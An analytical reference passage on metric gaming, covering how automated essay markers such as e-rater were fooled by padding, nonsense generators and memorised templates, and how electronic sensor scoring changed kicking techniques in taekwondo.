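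Page accepted that a computer could not measure good writing directly. He called the qualities he was interested in trins, short for intrinsic variables, and the things a computer could count in their place proxes, which this reference calls proxies. Diction was one of his trins. A student with better diction will probably use rarer words, so the share of words missing from a list of common ones could serve as its prox. Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that half a century later, essay marking had not really progressed beyond this formulation.

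Page's program and four human judges marked the same essays, and Page printed the correlations between all five without revealing which was the computer. The correlations between the program's marks and the humans' ranged from 0.48 to 0.53, and those among the humans ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. The program had the lowest average correlation of the five, but one human's was only slightly higher.

The project lapsed in the 1970s, when students had little access to computers and typists had to enter essays on punched cards. Page revived it after microcomputers arrived. His later models used 30 to 40 variables, and he thought it would be hard to coach a writer on all of them at once. He added that a writer who had mastered them all would quite likely be a good writer.

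### Fitting a marker to human scores

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation, runs the GRE for applicants to graduate school and the TOEFL for learners of English. It has used its own marker, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that used a small set of features and could apply one scoring model to every topic in a test.

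ETS fits the model to essays that human readers have already marked, on a scale of 1 to 6 for the GRE. The program calculates about a dozen features for each essay. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list features including errors of grammar, usage and mechanics; sophistication of vocabulary; word length; sentence variety; organisation; and development. Some of these measures are narrower than their names suggest. According to Perelman, e-rater calculated organisation and development from the number and length of an essay's "discourse elements", which are roughly its paragraphs.

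A linear regression then combines the features into a predicted score:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

The x terms are the features and the b terms are their weights. The regression uses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and human scores. ETS rescales the predictions to match the spread of the human scores, then checks them on essays it kept out of the fitting.

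Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, ran this check on two GRE tasks and one TOEFL task. Candidates argue for a position in the GRE's issue task and assess someone else's reasoning in its argument task. The generic version of e-rater used the same weights for every topic in a task. The other version used separate weights for each topic and added two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same topic.

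| Task | Correlation between two human readers | Reader and generic e-rater | Reader and topic-specific e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE argument | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GRE issue | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| TOEFL essay | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

On two of the tasks, e-rater agreed with a human reader more closely than a second human reader did. This is possible because each reader makes individual errors, while the regression averages over the habits of many readers. If two readers correlate at 0.74 and their errors are independent, a program that reproduced the average score of a very large panel would correlate with either reader at √0.74, or about 0.86. E-rater's correlation on the issue task was 0.79, between 0.74 and 0.86.

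The vocabulary features added almost nothing, so Attali and colleagues concluded that human readers had not given much weight to content in these tasks. Another possibility is that comparing vocabulary is a poor way to measure content.

These correlations come from essays that candidates wrote in the ordinary way, and among such essays the proxies are reasonable, since long essays did tend to be good. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine for the GRE® Issue and Argument Prompts*, looked at essays that e-rater had rejected as too long. Most had between 800 and 1,000 words, and human readers had given the top mark to 35 per cent of these on the issue task and 74 per cent on the argument task.

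Suppose a program adds half a mark for every 100 words because human marks rise at that rate in its sample. A student whose 400-word essay deserves a 3 could paste the same 400 words in again and get a 5, while a human reader would probably take marks off. Testing the program's agreement with human readers on the original sample would not reveal this flaw, because nobody in the sample had pasted an essay twice. Perelman compares such proxies to a wall of books, which usually means that the owner is well read, although decorators can buy books by the foot.

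The same objection applies to claims that machines mark as accurately as people. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) complains that in a widely publicised 2012 study that made this claim, the researchers never defined the quality they were measuring, and half of their samples were short single-paragraph answers instead of essays.

### Experts try to mislead e-rater

ETS invited critics to try to fool its automated essay marker, e-rater. For *Stumping e-rater®*, a study first published in 2001, Powers, Burstein and colleagues recruited 27 writers, including undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS specialists in writing assessment. The writers received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it searched for. Powers and colleagues asked them to write two essays on each of two GRE topics, one that would score higher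 than it deserved and one that would score lower, and to explain why.

Two trained readers marked the 63 essays that came in. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer intended, so they served as held-out judges. Powers and colleagues subtracted the readers' average from e-rater's score. The writers had made a prediction for 54 of the essays:

| Gap in the direction the writer predicted | Written to score too high | Written to score too low |
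|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 points, or between 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| No gap, or a gap in the other direction | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 24 |

The writers succeeded in inflating the score 26 times out of 30, and 20 of those essays gained at least a full point on a six-point scale. They were much less successful at lowering it. This difference is consistent with a formula that rewards countable features, since a writer can add those to a bad essay more easily than disguise good writing. It also offers some reassurance to critics who feared that a machine would mark down brilliant but unusual prose, although 24 attempts to lower the score are too few to settle the question.

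The two human readers still agreed with each other on these strange essays, with a correlation of 0.82. E-rater's correlations with them were only 0.42 and 0.37, about half what the later version achieved on ordinary essays. The most effective tricks were the crudest. One writer repeated the same paragraphs several times, and another repeated one paragraph with a few key words changed and the sentences reordered. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

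These writers knew more about e-rater than most candidates do, so their success rate may overstate the danger. But they wrote without seeing any scores, whereas a candidate who pays for practice tests can submit an essay, look at the score, and try again.

ETS changed the system in response. Powers and colleagues report that later versions flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them directly to human readers. Other flags cover essays that wander off topic or are unusually long or short. In the trials by Ramineni and colleagues, the flags caught 96 per cent of the issue essays and 93 per cent of the argument essays that a human had scored zero.

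ETS also limited e-rater's influence on scores. When it introduced the program for the GRE in 2008, a human read every essay. Under the rule that Ramineni and colleagues describe, the human's score stands if e-rater's is within half a point of it. Otherwise a second human reads the essay and the two human scores are averaged, so e-rater's score is never part of the result. By 2020, according to the ETS web page that Perelman quotes, candidates received the average of the human and machine scores when the two closely agreed. If that still meant within half a point, e-rater could shift an essay's score by a quarter of a point at most. A trick that raises e-rater's score therefore raises the GRE essay score much less.

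### Nonsense essays and the detector

Supporters of machine marking had told Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that he decided to try another computer, which was less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) in four weekly meetings. A user enters up to three keywords, and the program produces an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish full of long, rare words.

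One GRE essay that earned the top score of 6 included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." E-rater's automatic comments praised such essays for their clear and insightful positions. BABEL's essays also scored well on three other markers. In his Curmudgucation column *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, the teacher Peter Greene reports that one product gave a nonsense essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6.

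Perelman listed 38 e-rater scores with the length of each essay, which also allows a rough test of padding. He lengthened many of the essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two BABEL texts made from the same keywords.

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 621–896 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 910–998 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 | 5.6 |

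The longer essays scored higher, and better arguments cannot explain this because none of the essays meant anything. Only five essays were short, but the difference in scores is large and agrees with what ETS has published about e-rater's features. E-rater did not score one essay of 1,071 words because it was over the length limit.

BABEL directly tested Page's claim about coaching. A generator that cannot write can still produce enough of the right features for a top score, so mastering the variables does not imply mastering writing. Perelman submitted the essays to Score It Now, a paid practice website where e-rater marked alone, so he did not test the GRE itself, in which a human reader would also have seen them. He used the practice site because ETS would give him direct access to e-rater only if he let it review his publications beforehand. Pearson, which makes a rival marker, refused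 him access.

Journalists later repeated the test with two nonsense essays, and each scored 4 out of 6. ETS was already working on the problem. Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 topics from tests for graduate study, teacher training and English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter on three of the five tasks but still scored the essays far too high.

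They then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from genuine ones with similar e-rater scores, using e-rater's own features. On essays kept out of training, it correctly identified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 genuine ones. The task was fairly easy because BABEL's vocabulary was so rare that its scores on that feature did not overlap with those of real candidates. A classifier can detect such an unusual combination of features even when a linear scoring formula adds credit for each rarer word.

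The detector could also flag honest candidates, so Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations. It flagged 90 essays across five tasks, or about one in 4,800. The abstract's figure of 76 covers only one of those tasks. Human readers had given one of the 90 essays a score of 2, and had either scored the others 1 or lower or judged them impossible to score. The detector therefore appears to affect almost no good writers.

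Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an examination room. Cahill and colleagues agreed that candidates were unlikely to produce such text, but ETS saw the detector as closing one known loophole and expected to close others as critics found them. Perelman thought it left the fault in place, since a candidate can still pad an essay and memorise long words without writing anything as extreme as BABEL's output. He is right that the detector's perfect result is little evidence of how it would handle such candidates' essays. Cahill and colleagues expected essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify.

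They also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the tasks, the most coherent BABEL essays were only as coherent as the least coherent real ones. On the fifth, in which candidates summarise and compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

### Changing real answers to test a marker

Higgins, Bejar and colleagues at ETS patented a test that resembles real gaming more closely (*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*, 2019). The tester runs a set of real answers through the automated marker, changes each answer in a way that should not improve it, and runs them through again. The difference between the two sets of scores shows how much the change raises marks. For example, if adding a list of topic words to 1,000 answers lifts the average from 3.2 to 3.6,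 that trick adds an average of 0.4 of a point on that marker.

One way to test whether a marking program can be gamed is to change an answer and compare its scores before and after. Differences in ability between candidates cannot explain a gain, because both versions come from the same answer. The tester doesn't need to know how the program works. Cahill and colleagues summarise an early use of this method by Higgins and Heilman (2014), who tested three open-source programs for marking short answers. They made answers longer and added words copied from the question and general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple changes had significant effects, and the programs varied greatly in how easily they could be gamed. Higgins and Heilman also found that a program's design alone was not enough to predict its weaknesses.

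Bejar and colleagues (2014) applied the same idea to e-rater, replacing up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores did not change. Perelman objected that 5 per cent of a 200-word essay is only ten words. A coached candidate might replace more words and also pad the essay, and a test of one small change cannot show the combined effect of several larger ones. The result does show that memorising a few synonyms would leave most candidates' scores unchanged.

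The test works only if the change doesn't affect quality. Random synonyms can make an essay worse, in which case even an unchanged score is too high. Having human readers mark a sample of the altered answers would show whether this had happened, but would make the test less convenient.

### Memorised templates

Candidates in English-proficiency tests have found templates more practical than BABEL. A candidate memorises fixed text and fills the gaps with words from the question. This is more flexible than memorising a complete essay, which is of little use when the test draws on many questions. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied essays from the Pearson Test of English (PTE), whose scores can affect a person's education, employment and right to live in a country.

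One template found online has more than 200 words of fixed text and four gaps. It opens with "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world" and then mentions numerous benefits in various fields, whatever the subject. The template supplies the length, rare words, linking phrases and varied sentences that earn high scores from a feature-based marker. Unlike BABEL's output, it is also mostly grammatical and vague enough to fit many topics. Coaches and social media influencers promote such templates as a sure way to a high score.

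Pearson built a detector that compares each answer with fragments of known templates, to catch candidates who combine several. It allows for small differences in wording. It then uses the number and percentage of words that match neither a template nor the question to decide whether the candidate relied heavily on memorised text. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, Pearson added a feature whose value rises when candidates use their own words.

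In a test on 106 answers, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that human experts had labelled as heavily templated and raised no false alarms among the other 51. It is deliberately cautious, which protects honest candidates but means it misses many templated answers. With so few answers tested, a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is still quite possible, and that would be serious for a test taken by large numbers of people. Before release, Pearson therefore also has people label a sample of the flagged answers.

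Human readers also have difficulty recognising templates. When pairs of readers labelled 4,000 answers as templated or not, they agreed on 77 per cent. Readers tend to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. The first readers labelled 71 per cent of these answers as templated, but Samant and colleagues do not say how Pearson selected the answers, so this is not an estimate for all candidates.

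Detection rates jumped after each release of the model and then declined over the following months. Pearson checked recent answers and online forums and found that candidates had mostly switched to new templates, rather than given them up, after hearing that "the algorithm" had changed. The company responded with new lists and an automatic method of discovering templates. It withheld the percentages and dates from the published graph, so outsiders cannot tell how large the jumps were or how quickly the rates fell.

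Advice to candidates also changed, with more of the online videos warning that a template alone would not earn a high score. Candidates also had to address the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words, and avoid mistakes. This is a modest success for the detector, because some of the effort that went into gaming the test now goes into writing English. Candidates who can pay for current coaching probably still adapt fastest.

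Templates and memorised passages may also explain part of an older anomaly in the GRE. On the issue task, e-rater scored candidates in China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes suggested that coaching schools taught candidates long passages, which e-rater rewarded but human readers marked down as slightly off topic. Perelman offers a second explanation, that e-rater misses many of the errors with "a" and "the" that are common among Mandarin speakers. The gap alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

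Test designers can make memorised text less useful instead of trying to detect it. ETS did this with the revised GRE by attaching different instructions to the same passage. One candidate might have to examine an argument's unstated assumptions, while another might have to say what evidence would strengthen or weaken it. A general essay on the topic would not answer either question. In a trial with 17,356 responses, e-rater agreed with human readers about as well on these tasks as on the old ones. The trial did not count towards candidates' results, so it could not show whether the new instructions would discourage memorisation when the score mattered.

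Spoken tests are open to the same strategy. An automated marker of spoken English typically transcribes the answer with speech recognition and measures features such as speaking rate and pauses. A candidate who recites a prepared answer may therefore sound more fluent than one who is thinking about the question. Test makers screen for this much as they do in writing. Cahill and colleagues describe a procedure by Yoon and colleagues (2018) that can set aside unscorable answers, spoken or written, when the recording or text arrives, when the program calculates its features, or when it produces the score. There is much less evidence on how much gaming raises scores in spoken tests than in essays.

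### Language models as markers

Newer marking services use large language models. The developer can give a general-purpose model the question, the marking criteria and the essay, and instruct it to return a score, instead of fitting weights to a list of features. Such a model responds to the meaning of words in context, so it would probably not give BABEL's gibberish a high score. But its score is still a proxy for the quality of the essay, and nobody can tell what it rewards by reading a dozen weights. For example, language models tend to favour longer answers when they compare answers written by AI systems.

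The journalist Todd Feathers tested two popular AI graders on 100 student essays from a public collection. Two experts had scored each essay from 1 to 6, and a third had settled any disagreement. Feathers reports in *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other* that the graders' scores often differed from the experts' and from each other. This is weaker agreement than e-rater achieved, since e-rater matched human readers well on ordinary essays and failed on unusual ones. His results are evidence about reliability rather than gaming, because the students had not written for these graders. The transformation test would suit language-model markers well because it needs only their scores.

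### Whether writing became more uniform

The studies of e-rater, BABEL and the PTE show that people can fool automated markers and that some candidates try. None of them measures whether students' writing became more alike after machine marking began.

There are reasons to expect machine marking to narrow style. The generic version of e-rater applies one set of weights to every topic, so a style that scores well on one topic will score well on the rest. The National Council of Teachers of English, in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, argues that machine marking makes teachers neglect what matters most in writing and gives them less reason to set inventive assignments. Perelman predicts more word lists, inflated prose and five-paragraph essays. Both are forecasts about teaching by opponents of the technology, and neither is based on a comparison of essays written before and after its introduction.

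Templates are the closest thing to direct evidence that style has narrowed, because candidates who memorise the same 200 words necessarily write similar essays. But Pearson has not published how many templates are in circulation or how many candidates use each one, and candidates have switched from old templates to new ones because of its detector. So the variety of essays could have risen or fallen.

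Uniform essays also appeared without machine marking. Perelman cites a 1983 article by Kenneth Bruffee about a placement test at Brooklyn College, where human readers found a batch of papers that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Those students had evidently prepared for human readers. Attributing a rise in uniformity to machine marking would therefore require a comparison with students who took a similar test marked by humans. Australia could provide that comparison, because it indefinitely postponed a plan to have machines mark the persuasive and narrative writing in its national school tests by 2020, after criticism from Perelman and others.

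## Sensor scoring in taekwondo, 2007 to 2026

In *Comparison of Patterns of Skill Actions between Analog and Electronic Protectors*, Cho, Eom and Jang (2020) counted the techniques that taekwondo competitors used at two university tournaments, one scored by judges and the other largely by sensors. Their counts are relevant to a long dispute over whether the sensors saved or ruined the sport. Nobody has made a similar comparison of essays written with and without machine scoring.

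### From "trembling shock" to a force threshold

Under the old system, three judges decided whether a kick had scored. It had to hit a legal target, make a sound and have a visible effect on the opponent, which the sport called "trembling shock". Juan Moreno, an American coach and double Olympic medallist, told Asia Times that the International Olympic Committee had once asked taekwondo's representatives what a point was, and that "trembling shock" was the best answer they could give. Corruption made the problem worse. In 2002 the secretary general of the international federation, now called World Taekwondo, admitted that people had manipulated matches.

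The federation first tried an electronic trunk protector in Chuncheon, South Korea, in March 2007. After disputed decisions at the 2008 Beijing Olympics, it used the protector at the 2009 world championships in Copenhagen and the 2012 London Olympics. The Olympics first used electronic headgear in 2016.

Athletes wear socks or footpads containing magnets or radio tags, and sensors in the protector detect the foot and measure the impact. If a kick to the trunk reaches the threshold that officials set before the competition for the weight division, age group and sex, the point appears on the scoreboard at once. *Comparison between the KPNP and Daedo Protection Scoring Systems* (Márquez, López-Gullón and colleagues, 2022) describes the two approved brands, Daedo, which uses electromagnetic detection, and KPNP, which uses radio-frequency tags. An early Adidas system had no magnets and responded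 only to compression. According to *From cumulative points to the 'Best of Three' system* (Almeida, Aedo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), it required a much harder kick to score, which suited the older, more powerful style.

Judges still scored punches and added the bonus for a turning kick, in which the athlete spins before striking. They also scored all kicks to the head until electronic headgear was introduced, and kicks to the uncovered face after that. For a kick to the face to score, two judges had to press their buttons within one second of each other.

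### Why a light kick is enough

Force beyond the threshold earns no extra points, although a harder kick may still unbalance or hurt the opponent.

Sensor scoring changes which leg an athlete should use. A back-leg kick travels further and usually lands harder, but the opponent has more time to see it and hit back. A front-leg kick is quicker, safer and weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of every 100 back-leg kicks land and 20 of every 100 front-leg kicks do. If judges looking for a powerful blow accept three quarters of the back-leg hits and a quarter of the front-leg hits, the back leg scores 9 times and the front leg 5. If a sensor registers all the back-leg hits and four fifths of the front-leg hits, the back leg scores 12 times and the front leg 16. The athlete can then do better by switching to the weaker kick, even though the sensor also registers every strong one.

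Udo Moenig, who teaches taekwondo at a South Korean university, counted kicks in four men's finals from the 2007 world championships, before sensor scoring, and four from 2015. Between the two sets of finals, the total number of front-leg kicks rose from 44 to 630, while back-leg kicks rose from 196 to 217 (Moenig, 2017, *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation*).

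The average finalist threw slightly more back-leg kicks in 2015 than in 2007, 27 against 24.5, while front-leg kicks rose from 5.5 to 79. Moenig nevertheless treats the reversed ratio as evidence that front-leg kicks replaced the more powerful back-leg ones. His method may exaggerate the increase in front-leg kicks, since he also counted kicks in which the leg was not fully extended, and he notes that proper kicks had become hard to tell from leg blocks and knee lifts. The ratio also varied widely between finalists. In 2015 one still used the back leg twice as often as the front, while Radik Isayev, who was 2.02 metres tall, used the front leg about twenty times as often as the back.

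Moenig argues that reach now matters more than strength, so coaches pick tall, thin athletes. He knew of no statistics on athletes' height and success that would test this. If he is right, part of the change in style came from coaches choosing athletes whose build suited the sensors.

#### Kicks improvised for the sensor

Some athletes also found movements that no textbook taught. In the "monkey kick", an athlete standing close to the opponent lifts a leg and taps the protector with the inner edge of the foot. An Iranian athlete used it heavily at the 2015 world championships. The "scorpion kick" follows a backward spin and swings up to the back of the opponent's head. Another new technique resembles a back kick, but the athlete does not turn the upper body, so the kick has little force.

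Moenig doubts that human judges would have given points for any of these. Under the federation's rules at the time, officials could not overrule the sensor, so a monkey kick that reached the threshold scored the same as a textbook kick to the trunk. In South Korea, referees began penalising the monkey kick and taking the points away.

The monkey kick is a clear case of metric gaming if a point is supposed to represent an effective blow. It is poor evidence of narrowing, because it added a technique to the sport. Moenig complains that the unconventional kicks limited the range of techniques, yet he lists at least half a dozen new ones. His complaint makes more sense as a judgement that athletes were replacing good techniques with bad ones.

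### University matches with and without sensors

Cho and colleagues compared two tournaments in South Korea. At the first, a Korean university championship in 2011, judges scored matches fought in conventional protectors. The second, the 2012 World University Championship, used electronic protectors. The researchers filmed 55 matches at each, with the same distribution across four weight classes. A former competitor watched the replays and called out each kick's target, type and result while an assistant entered them and one of the researchers checked the entries.

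The study sorted 18 types of kick into five groups, four aimed at the trunk and one at the head. Competitors kicked about as often at both tournaments, but far fewer of their kicks scored at the one that used sensors.

| Group of kicks | Share of all kicks, conventional | Share of all kicks, electronic | Scored, conventional | Scored, electronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundhouse | 56.5% | 44.7% | 39.4% | 10.7% |
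| Double roundhouse | 8.6% | 7.6% | 29.7% | 7.9% |
| Turning | 13.5% | 8.7% | 21.6% | 7.0% |
| Pushing | 11.1% | 19.3% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Head | 10.4% | 19.8% | 26.2% | 12.6% |
| All kicks | 2,433 | 2,483 | 32.2% | 9.5% |

Matches had about 14 scoring kicks each when judges scored them and about 4 when sensors did. This drop is hard to reconcile with the complaint that any touch scores. The sensors may have missed many kicks that judges would have accepted, the judges may have been generous, or the opponents in 2012 may have been harder to hit. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

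The number of kicks to the head almost doubled, from 252 to 491. Headgear had no sensors yet, so judges scored these kicks at both tournaments. Competitors may have turned to the head because the trunk had become so hard to score on. If a head kick is worth three points and a roundhouse to the trunk is worth one, the success rates at the conventional tournament imply 79 points from 100 head kicks and 39 from 100 roundhouses. With the sensors, the same calculation gives 38 and 11, so the head kick went from yielding twice as many points as the roundhouse to yielding three and a half times as many.

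Video review gave athletes another reason to kick to the head. Moenig reports that from 2009 officials told judges to award a point for any contact between foot and head, because nobody could tell from a screen how hard a kick had landed. A light front-leg kick to the face was therefore enough to score, though no sensor was involved.

Pushing kicks also became more common. Cho and colleagues suggest that competitors chose them because a push needs only enough force to set off the sensor. But only 24 of the 479 pushing kicks at the electronic tournament scored, the lowest rate of any group, which does not fit this explanation well. Competitors may have used them mainly to keep an opponent away, and Moenig describes front-leg pushes as taekwondo's version of the boxer's jab.

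The fall in turning kicks is the finding that best supports the critics, who prize these kicks above all others, but the sensors do not seem to have put turning kicks at a particular disadvantage. Turning kicks scored 55 per cent as often as roundhouses under the judges and 65 per cent as often with the sensors. Only 15 turning kicks scored at the electronic tournament, too few to establish that their relative success improved, but there is no sign that it fell sharply.

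#### Light and heavy divisions

The overall figures combine opposite changes in the lighter and heavier weight classes. In the two lighter classes, up to 68 kilograms, head kicks rose from 6.5 per cent of all kicks to 33.5 per cent. In the two heavier classes, they fell from 13.3 per cent to 1.4 per cent, or from 183 kicks to 15. A sensor in the trunk protector could plausibly lead lighter athletes to aim at the head, but it is hard to see why it would make heavier athletes almost stop doing so. Differences in who entered each tournament could explain the split at least as well.

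### Did the mix of kicks narrow?

The published counts are detailed enough to calculate the effective number of styles, with the five groups as the styles. At the conventional tournament, the entropy is

H = −(0.565 ln 0.565 + 0.086 ln 0.086 + 0.135 ln 0.135 + 0.111 ln 0.111 + 0.104 ln 0.104) = 1.28,

so the effective number is e^1.28, or 3.6. The same calculation for the electronic tournament gives an entropy of 1.41 and an effective number of 4.1. The maximum for five groups is 5.

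Measured by entropy, the kicks were more varied with the sensors. The roundhouse, which had made up more than half of all kicks, lost ground to the head kick and the pushing kick, and this evened out the mix more than the decline of the prized turning kicks made it uneven. Critics who say that taekwondo has narrowed often seem to mean that it has lost the kicks they most admired, but entropy depends only on how often each kick is used.

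| | Effective number, conventional | Effective number, electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter classes | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Heavier classes | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| All classes | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Variety rose among the lighter athletes and fell among the heavier ones, so if the sensors caused either change, their effect on variety was not uniform.

The result also depends on the grouping. Ten of the 18 kicks fall into the head group, and the paper does not give separate counts for them. If competitors had used all ten equally at the conventional tournament in 2011 but only one at the electronic tournament in 2012, the effective number would be 4.6 for 2011 and still 4.1 for 2012, with the other four groups left undivided. That would reverse the conclusion. This case is extreme, but the critics do say that front-leg kicks to the head crowded out the others. The figures also describe the whole field, so they cannot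 show whether individual competitors used fewer kinds of kick.

Even a reliable change in variety would be hard to attribute to the sensors. The first tournament was a Korean championship and the second an international one, so many of the competitors must have been different people. Cho and colleagues also describe new rules, introduced around the London Olympics, that gave three points for a head kick and an extra point for a spinning one. The kicks were not independent either, since one athlete who favored head kicks could add dozens to the total, and the paper's very small p-values do not account for this. They show that the two sets of kicks differed, but not that the protector caused the difference.

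### Two brands of sensor

Márquez and colleagues came closer to testing the device itself. They analysed two elite tournaments from 2019 with the same format and rules. The one in Chiba, Japan, used KPNP sensors, and the one in Sofia, Bulgaria, used Daedo's. The study covers 112 bouts, 56 with each brand and 14 in each of the eight Olympic weight categories. Competitors landed 827 scoring kicks, 331 with KPNP and 496 with Daedo.

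The gap was much larger for women. In 28 bouts with each brand, they scored 119 kicks with KPNP and 254 with Daedo, while the men scored 212 and 242. Márquez and colleagues concluded that KPNP's thresholds were too high, at least for women, and suggested lowering them. A lower threshold would probably register more good kicks and more weak ones, much as Italy's proposed compromise timing in fencing would have registered more thrusts and more flicks.

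The mix of scoring kicks differed between the two sensor brands. The bandal, a roundhouse to the trunk, was the most common with both, at 47 per cent of scoring kicks with KPNP and 51 per cent with Daedo. Hooking kicks, which swing outwards and strike with the heel or sole, made up 11.5 per cent with KPNP and 4 per cent with Daedo. Side kicks made up 11 per cent with KPNP and 15.5 per cent with Daedo, and roundhouses to the head about 8 and 14.5 per cent. A quarter of scoring kicks with KPNP landed on the opponent's back or the back of the head, compared with 44 per cent with Daedo.

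Across the 11 types of kick in the study, the effective number of scoring techniques works out at 5.2 with KPNP and 4.6 with Daedo. Scoring kicks were more varied with KPNP, the brand on which it was harder to score. These figures cannot be compared with the 3.6 and 4.1 from the university tournaments, because they divide kicks into more types and leave out the kicks that failed.

Márquez and colleagues conclude that athletes behave differently with the two brands, but they recorded only kicks that scored. Athletes at both tournaments could have thrown the same kicks, with Daedo's sensors registering more of the side kicks and KPNP's more of the hooks. The results are good evidence that the equipment affects which techniques score, and therefore what a coach should have athletes practise before a given tournament, but weaker evidence that athletes had already adapted.

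Márquez and colleagues acknowledge that not all the athletes took part in both tournaments. They also cite a laboratory comparison that found the opposite: college athletes kicking a dummy scored more often with KPNP. Another study they cite tested a Daedo protector on two days and found significant differences in 9 of 12 areas. If a sensor varies that much, some of the apparent difference between brands may come from differences between individual protectors.

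### Fairness against technique

In a talk reported by Asia Times, Steven Capener, an American academic in Seoul and former world-class fighter, called modern taekwondo "pretty much a laughing stock" and said that anything that touched the protector could score. He blamed the federation, which he said had adopted the sensors because it could not trust its own referees. Moenig makes a similar case at greater length but concedes that the sensors ended accusations of match manipulation and greatly reduced scoring disputes.

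The coaches and officials whom Asia Times interviewed at the Chiba tournament all agreed that electronic scoring had made the sport fair. Philippe Bouedo, a member of World Taekwondo's technical committee, said that coaches and athletes now found it easier to accept a result. But sensors do not stop coaches from fixing selection or selling university places. Capener counted 742 corruption complaints about taekwondo in South Korea between 2014 and 2017.

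Jay Park, a Canadian coach, credited the sensors and their rules with opening up the sport. He said that they allowed unconventional techniques, which let countries with no tradition in taekwondo win by whatever means worked. Athletes from Côte d'Ivoire and Jordan have since won Olympic gold medals, although Asia Times attributes the success of poorer countries to the low cost of the sport. But Park also said that the various spinning kicks he had taught his daughter Skylar, an Olympic hopeful, had become riskier, though she still used them.

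Gary Hall, performance director of the British team, doubted that the machine had caused the loss of spectacular kicks. He argued that South Korea's professionals could land spins and knockouts in the 1980s and 1990s because many of their opponents were amateurs, and that such kicks would have become harder to land under any scoring system as other teams caught up. Moreno added that people exaggerated how good the old matches were, since many had little action. Moenig's own history supports Moreno. In it, Moenig dates the passive style to the 1980s and the perception that matches were boring to the 1990s, before the sensors were introduced.

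If Hall is right that better opponents caused the spinning kick's decline, the kick should have declined at about the same rate in competitions that kept human judges. If the critics are right that the sensors caused it, the decline should have come mainly where federations used them. Neither side has offered such a comparison.

### Paying more for turning kicks

World Taekwondo responded to the loss of spectacular kicks mainly by raising their point value. The multitask model supports much the same approach, since giving a neglected quality more weight should draw effort back to it.

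| Technique | 2012 | 2018 to 2025 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick to the trunk | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Turning kick to the trunk | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Kick to the head | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Turning kick to the head | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A turning kick to the trunk rose from two points in 2012 to four in 2018, but the plain kick also doubled in value, so a turning kick was worth two plain kicks in 2012 and again from 2018. Between those years, the turning kick to the trunk gained value only relative to kicks to the head. The ratio was lower under the 2017 rules, for which Almeida and colleagues list three points for a turning kick to the trunk and two for a plain one.

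An athlete must also consider what the opponent will score in return. In an invented example, 100 plain kicks to the trunk score 10 times, for 20 points, and allow 3 successful two-point counterattacks, for a net gain of 14. If 100 turning kicks score 6 times at four points each, they earn 24 points. But spinning briefly turns the athlete's back on the opponent, and if that allows 8 successful two-point counterattacks, the net gain is only 8. With these figures, a turning kick would have to be worth more than five points to be the better choice.

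The evidence from 2019 suggests that the bonus was too small. Márquez and colleagues recorded 827 scoring kicks, of which only 30 (3.6 per cent) were turning kicks, and found no difference between the brands. They concluded that the two extra points had not influenced how often athletes used turning kicks. This goes slightly too far, because athletes might have used even fewer without the bonus.

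World Taekwondo's *Amendment Proposal to the WT Competition Rules and Interpretations*, in force from January 2026, makes a turn double the value of any kick. This raises turning kicks to the head to six points and leaves those to the trunk at four. The stated reason is to make scoring simpler for the public. The change will probably have little direct effect, since turning kicks to the head accounted for 5 of the 827 scoring kicks in 2019.

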